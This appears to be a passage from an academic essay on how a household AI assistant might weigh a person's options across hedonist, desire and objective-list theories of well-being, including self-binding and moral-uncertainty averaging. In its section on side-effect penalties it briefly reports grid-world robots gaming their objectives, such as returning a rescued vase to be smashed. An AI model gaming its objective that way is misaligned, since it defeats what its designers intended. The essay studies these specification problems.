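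An objective-list theorist would block the television because the choir offers company, and would have the same reason to block it if the person had never asked. They might also refuse some requests. Suppose the monk, newly curious about gardening, asks for a lock on the monastery gate so that he won't be tempted. His considered ranking puts prayer first, so gardening counts as a temptation in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. A theorist who thinks the garden would give him a fuller life will see his curiosity as good sense. If autonomy is on the list, it supports both sides, because the monk exercises autonomy by choosing the lock, but the lock leaves him fewer choices later.

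### Sugden's responsible person

Sugden thinks it is a mistake to look for the one self whose preferences should take priority. People's preferences are often unstable even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) reports that people given the same two options twice within a few minutes switch their choice about a quarter of the time.

Sugden's main example is Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. It costs £11, and in the next period he can sell it back for £9. Joe likes risk when he is unhappy and dislikes it when he is happy, and his mood in each period is random. He starts out unhappy and buys the ticket. If he is happy in the next period, he sells it at a £2 loss. Sugden assigns values to the outcomes for Joe in each mood. Not buying is worth 0 to him in either mood, and buying and then selling is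 worth −1. Buying and keeping the ticket is worth 2 to unhappy Joe and −2 to happy Joe.

| What Joe is free to do | Expected value to unhappy Joe | Expected value to happy Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, and sell back later | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Buy, but not sell back | 2 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Joe's earlier and later selves would each like to constrain the other. No weighted average of their preferences ranks full freedom best, because it is the only arrangement that lets Joe lose £2. Yet Sugden thinks Joe could reasonably prefer it. On Sugden's view, the continuing Joe is whichever self is acting at each moment. He bought when he wanted to buy and later sold when he wanted to sell, so he can accept both choices as his own and value having been free to make them.

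In *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage*, Sugden (2010) builds on this idea of people as responsible agents rather than rational ones. A responsible person treats all their past, present and future choices as their own, however inconsistent they are. An extra option is always good for such a person, in the sense that they can do more of what they turn out to want. A defender of option counting can therefore support the flexibility axiom without assuming that people choose well.

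Christian Schubert objected in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) that the responsible person is not a convincing role model. People who are unsure of their future preferences do not always reject constraints on themselves, and he sees no reason why they should. Dold and Schubert give the example of an alcoholic who locks the spirits in a cupboard and throws away the only key. Sugden's ideal person may use willpower but would never lock the spirits away. Dold and Schubert find this distinction hard to defend and argue that Sugden's preference for the self who acts is as arbitrary as other economists' preference for the self who plans.

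*Taking Psychology Seriously* makes a different criticism, that opportunities alone don't give people the sense of being in control of what they do, which Sugden cares about. People also need what the paper calls agentic capabilities, which would include the ability to reflect on what they want. Someone who opens the fridge out of habit every night has the opportunity to do otherwise but may not feel in control.

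Sugden, in a reply also titled *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, says that a responsible person need not follow unexamined impulses. Their future self can also stop and think, so endorsing its choices is only "a delegation of future decisions to itself in the future". But he concedes that some people want outside help against harmful and addictive products, that wanting this help need not be irresponsible, and that his criterion may need amending for these cases. He considers them exceptional, and complains that critics neglect the much more common cases in which people are merely inconsistent and don't want to be bound.

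This is a fair defence of a rule for public policy, which was what Sugden wanted. It gives less support to an objective that counts options, because Sugden says the tradition he defends, in which producers supply whatever consumers want and will pay for, does not rest on a judgement about well-being. Joe can endorse both of his choices and still be £2 poorer, which is worse by the standards of both moods. According to conclusion (3), the assistant serves a person's well-being, and anyone who adopts Sugden's argument for options has to give up that claim or find another argument for it.

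Dold and Schubert's alternative also has trouble with neutrality. They recognize that criticizing preferences for failing to make people happy is irrelevant to anyone who isn't a hedonist. So they propose to judge the process by which preferences form, by asking whether the person can accept it as their own. A hedonist could object that this is just as partisan. If two processes leave someone equally happy, a hedonist has no reason to care which of them the person would accept.

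### Binding oneself as one more option

A defender could try to satisfy everyone by counting binding oneself as an option. The assistant then offers a lock for the cake cupboard and lets the person decide each morning whether to use it. The person with the craving will lock the cupboard, because the menu with only salad is worth 5 and the menu with both is worth 2. A person with uncertain tastes will leave it open. Each of them does at least as well as they would without the lock, as premise (1) requires.

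*Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall 2013) models someone who has both problems. The person first chooses a set of menus, then a menu from that set, and finally an item from the menu. To see why the middle step helps, suppose there is an even chance that tomorrow is a colleague's birthday. On an ordinary day, the values are as before. On a birthday, cake has a considered value of 5 and salad 1, and cake is as tempting as on an ordinary day.

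- If the person commits to salad today, the average value is (5 + 1)/2 = 3.
- If they keep both options open until lunchtime, it is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5.
- If they wait until tomorrow morning, find out whether it is a birthday, and then decide whether to lock up the cake, it is (5 + 5)/2 = 5.

The option to commit later is therefore worth more to this person than either committing now or never committing. But an objective that counts options may not capture that value. If the assistant counts only final meals, the person can reach the same two meals with or without the lock, so the lock adds nothing. If the assistant counts whole sequences of events, the lock turns two sequences into three (salad with the cupboard locked, salad with it open, and cake), and the score rises from 1 bit to 1.58. The result again depends on what the designer counts as an outcome. Sugden says his formal analysis gives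 zero value to opportunities to restrict one's future opportunities. Everything on a menu with only salad is also on a menu with both salad and cake.

A harder problem arises at lunchtime if the person has locked the cupboard and has only one option left. An assistant that maximizes options at every moment has a reason to open the cupboard and restore the second, especially if the person is now asking for cake. Strotz's paper opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up and to tighten his bonds if he begs for release. A crew that cared only about maximizing his options would untie him.

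Sugden notes that competitive markets have the same weakness. Firms sell constraints to people who want to be bound, and ways of escaping to people who no longer do. Some constraints therefore work only if a law forbids the sale of the escape. An assistant would have to impose a constraint and then refuse to lift it. Heitzig and Potham's robot can make binding promises about its own behaviour, but it makes them in order to raise people's power. With only the two meals on its list of goals, keeping the cupboard shut lowers the total from 1.36 to 1, so the robot would have no reason to promise to do so.

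A designer could add a rule that the assistant must honour a person's request to be bound. That would solve the problem for Odysseus, but it gives the earlier self authority over the later one, which counting options cannot justify. It also lets people bind themselves badly. Most of the savers in John's trial ended up paying penalties they had chosen. In Joe's case, unhappy Joe would gladly give up his right to sell the ticket, and happy Joe considers that the worst of the three arrangements. Someone who knows they make rash promises when they are gloomy might want the assistant to remove the option of binding themselves, and the question of which self to obey then applies to whether binding should be allowed at all.

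A waiting period would reduce the risk. The assistant could block the television only if the person asks on two different days, and lift the block after a month unless they renew it. Holders of all three theories might well agree to this for television and cake. It would suit an alcoholic less well, because a craving could stop them from renewing the block. How long the wait and the block should last depends on how bad losing the option would be for the person compared with taking it.

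## Rankings of option sets that several theories can accept

No measure so far has ranked Evening A and Evening B in a way that a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist would all accept. A developer could leave that pair unranked and have the assistant act only where the three theorists agree.

### Agreement on every theory

Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, starts from a collection of preference orderings, any of which the person might turn out to have. One option set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best under every ordering in the collection:

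S ≽ T if and only if max uᵢ(S) ≥ max uᵢ(T) for every ordering i

S offers more if its best option is also strictly better under at least one ordering.

This can work even when the orderings disagree about every pair of options. Foster imagines Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films who wants dancing and no fights on some nights, and fights and no dancing on others. She ranks four films, w, x, y and z, in one order in the first mood and in the reverse order in the second. In either mood, a choice between w and z is better than a choice between x and y, because w is her favourite in one mood and z in the other.

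How many pairs the ranking can compare depends on which orderings are in the collection. With a single ordering, it becomes the indirect-utility ranking. With every logically possible ordering, S ranks at least as high as T only if S contains everything in T, which leaves most pairs unranked. Foster completes the ranking by counting the options that a set effectively includes, meaning those that something in the set matches or beats under every ordering. With one ordering, this count again gives the indirect-utility ranking. With all of them, no other option matches or beats a given option every time, so a designer who assumes nothing about preferences but insists on ranking every pair ends up counting the options in each set, as in the cardinality ranking.

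In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) uses a similar order to rank positions by power. One position ranks at least as high as another only if it is at least as good under every utility function. Measures that express power as a single number, such as empowerment, can disagree only about pairs that this order leaves unranked. Evenings A and B are such a pair because neither includes all of the other's options.

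Requiring agreement among only three theories of well-being, rather than among all possible orderings, should settle more comparisons. Suppose there is also an Evening C, on which an old friend comes to dinner and the person has no other option. The theorists rank the options for this person as follows, and each considers the five comedies on Evening A equally good.

| | From best to worst |
|---|---|
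| Hedonist | dinner, comedies, choir, workshop |
| Desire theorist | choir, dinner, workshop, comedies |
| Objective-list theorist | dinner, choir and workshop (tied), comedies |

Evening C ranks above Evening A, because all three theorists prefer the dinner to any of the comedies. Counting options would have put Evening A first, five to one. The other two pairs remain unranked because the theorists disagree about them. The hedonist prefers A to B and the others prefer B to A, while the desire theorist prefers B to C and the others prefer C to B. The assistant can still find improvements, since an evening that offered both the dinner and the choir would rank above all three.

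Foster's count would fill the gaps in the ranking, but the order it gives can depend on what counts as one option. Evening C effectively includes seven options (the dinner, the workshop and the five comedies), Evening A includes five and Evening B two. If the five comedies count as one option, television, the scores are three for C, two for B and one for A. Evening C comes first either way, but A and B swap places.

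When the uncompleted ranking orders a pair, it is neutral in verdict among the theories on the list, and nearly neutral in justification provided the person will choose well. It isn't neutral in content, because the assistant has to work out what is best for this person on each theory. Somebody also has to draw up the list of theories. Adding a theory can make ranked pairs unranked, but never the reverse. Desire theory alone has several versions, and adding one that counted only tonight's wish for television would leave Evenings A and C unranked.

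Replacing preferences with theories raises a further difficulty. Kamala will know what mood she is in when she picks a film on Thursday evening, but nobody will know by then which theory of well-being is true. Foster describes a stricter test that Sen suggested for people who must choose before their uncertainty is resolved. S ranks at least as high as T only if some single option in S is at least as good as everything in T under every ordering. Evening C still beats Evening A on this test. But Kamala's choice between w and z no longer beats x and y, and a set without one option that is best under every ordering doesn't even rank as high as itself.

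Uncertainty also makes safe options valuable. Film w is worth 5 to Kamala in one mood and −5 in the other, z is worth −3 and 3, and y is worth 0 in both. If she knows her mood, she will never pick y when w and z are available, but if she doesn't, picking y avoids the risk of a miserable night. Someone unsure about theories of well-being may likewise want an evening that is fairly good on all of them. But adding such an evening doesn't raise a set in the effective-freedom ranking if, for each theory, the set already contains a better option.

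### Averaging over the theories

An average can reward such compromises. Let pᵢ be the probability that theory i is true and vᵢ(x) the value of option x on that theory. The score of an option is

V(x) = Σ pᵢ × vᵢ(x)

and the score of a set is that of its highest-scoring option. This ranks every pair. Most of the literature concerns moral theories, which are about what people ought to do, but the method is the same. *Accounting for Context* (2026), for instance, defines a weighted mean of this kind for ranking an AI system's actions, with weights that depend on the context.

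Averaging the theories' values is a problem because they have no common unit. In the table of values below, the hedonist holds that the gap between the dinner and the choir is four times the gap between the dinner and a comedy. Multiplying all the hedonist's numbers by a thousand would leave that claim unchanged, but hedonism would then determine almost every average. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) compares this to measuring one theory in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". One theory can also dominate without any mistake about units. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) objects that a theory on which most situations have enormous stakes can determine what an agent does even if the agent thinks the theory is very unlikely to be true.

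To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only hedonism and one objective-list theory are in play, and each is 50% likely to be true.

| | Dinner | Each comedy | Choir | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Objective-list theorist | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best options on all theories as equally good and the worst as equally bad. The table already does this because both scales run from 0 to 10. A comedy scores 4 and the choir 4.5, so Evening B ranks above Evening A.

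MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that Lockhart's rule gives too much influence to theories that put almost everything at one end of the scale or the other. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. Under the rule, a lie is as bad on the second theory as that agony is on the first, so she is forbidden to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

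For theories that have no common unit, they would instead equalize the variance, which measures how widely a theory's values spread around their average. They argue that this gives each theory influence in proportion to its probability. But the variance depends on how many times each value appears. If television counts as one option, dividing each theorist's values by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) gives the choir 1.20 and a comedy 0.97. If the five channels count separately, a comedy scores 1.22 and the choir 1.19, so Evening A overtakes Evening B. This happens because counting five comedies near the top of the hedonist's scale lowers the standard deviation of the hedonist's values, and dividing by a smaller number leaves larger differences between them.

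MacAskill and colleagues recognize this problem and assign each option a share of the whole space of options. Splitting television into channels then divides its share among them, so the result stays the same. But someone has to set the original shares. The choir wins if all four options get a quarter each, but the comedy wins if television gets five-eighths and the others get an eighth each.

They also think some theories really are comparable, because of their content. In their example, Abel doesn't know whether only pleasure has value, only artistic and scientific accomplishment, or both. But he is sure that if both matter, a large amount of pleasure is worth 100 and a large accomplishment 200. It seems reasonable for him to use the same rate when comparing the two narrower theories. Lockhart's rule would instead make him value the pleasure and the accomplishment equally in that comparison.

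A developer could connect hedonism and a list theory that omits pleasure in the same way, through a longer list that includes both pleasure and friendship. This is probably the most sensible way to get a common scale, but it makes the developer's exchange rate between pleasure and friendship part of the measure. Another of their characters, Beth, believes that pleasure and accomplishment cannot be compared at all, so she would reject any exchange rate between them.

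Averaging gives a complete ranking, but only by giving up neutrality in content and, on each disputed pair, neutrality in verdict. At best, it ensures that no theory has more influence across many decisions than its probability warrants. Neutrality in justification is limited too, because someone who is unsure about the theories has reason to accept that arrangement but a convinced hedonist does not. Averaging also requires more information than Foster's ranking, since the assistant must know how much better one option is than another on each theory, not just which is better. With all this information, the assistant could simply arrange the option with the highest average, so the only remaining reason to offer a choice is that it may have misjudged the person.

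### Reach as a limit

Given that possibility of error, an assistant could instead pursue some other aim, such as carrying out the person's instructions, under a rule against shrinking their options below a baseline. Heitzig and Potham mention a rule of this kind, which requires that long-term human power never decrease, or never fall below its starting level. They warn that it may be impossible to satisfy. If the choir is about to disband and the assistant can't save or replace it, for example, every course of action breaks the rule.

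A strict rule can also forbid ordinary help. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that can't make an omelette because it must always be able to return to its starting state, and it can't unbreak the eggs. The paper replaces the prohibition with a penalty that a sufficiently important task can outweigh. But then the designer has to decide how much lost reach a task justifies.

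The baseline is harder to choose than it looks. Krakovna and colleagues tested three in small grid worlds:

- The starting state. In a sushi restaurant, a robot took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating it would make the starting state unreachable.
- What would have happened if the robot had never acted. A robot earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the robot.
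- What would have happened if the robot had done nothing at the latest step. This avoided both kinds of behaviour, but it has trouble when doing nothing is a disaster. If the robot is driving on a winding road, the baseline is a crash, so spilling coffee in the car costs it nothing.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) traces each baseline to an assumption about which parts of the situation are already as they should be. A household assistant using the first baseline would resist a person who wants to give away the television, and one using the second could undo its own help.

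The limit also needs a way of describing losses. If the assistant only has to keep a total score from falling, it can replace the choir with another channel. Krakovna and colleagues object to penalizing reductions in empowerment for this reason, since empowerment can stay the same when a robot destroys one option and supplies another. Their own measure, relative reachability, compares each state separately and adds up only the losses, so a gain in one place can't offset a loss elsewhere. Applied to a person's options, this would stop the assistant from trading the choir for a channel, and no one would first have to decide which is worth more.

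The rule still requires deciding what counts as a separate option. If every volume setting is an option, replacing the remote control with a simpler one breaks the rule. If the assistant records only the person's location, it could remove the television without breaking the rule. Options also need weights again if the rule tolerates small losses, since somebody has to decide which losses are small. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, perhaps learning the weights from human feedback.

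However, fewer of these decisions affect what the assistant does. In the earlier example, the person's niece produced the comedy on channel 4, and the person could learn from a master carpenter at the workshop's window bench. All three theorists mind losing the choir, only the desire theorist minds losing channel 4, and only the objective-list theorist minds losing the window bench. None of them sees a loss if the assistant adds a dinner with a friend and changes nothing else.

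A developer could forbid losses that any theory recognizes, or only losses that every theory recognizes. Both rules protect the choir and permit the dinner, and they differ only about channel 4 and the bench. The first rule makes the assistant more cautious. When the assistant had to maximize the count, choosing between the corresponding ways of combining the theories instead changed which evening ranked first.

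A limit that protects everything any of the theories values comes closest to neutrality in justification, because holders of every theory can accept some insurance against irreversible mistakes. It is not neutral in content, because the developer needs to know which losses matter on each theory, though not which of two option sets is better overall. It is also not neutral in verdict about some losses, since protecting channel 4 helps a desire theorist but may prevent something a hedonist wants.

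The main drawback of a strict limit is that it would make an assistant less useful. The assistant could not lock the cake cupboard for someone who asked it to, or accept a place for them on a course that would make choir practice impossible. An exception for losses the person requests would allow both, but it would restore the dispute over whether Monday's request or Thursday's should count. The limit also leaves open what the assistant should do within it. If it carries out instructions, its aim is closest to a desire theory that counts actual desires, and a hedonist or an objective-list theorist would want it to aim at something else.
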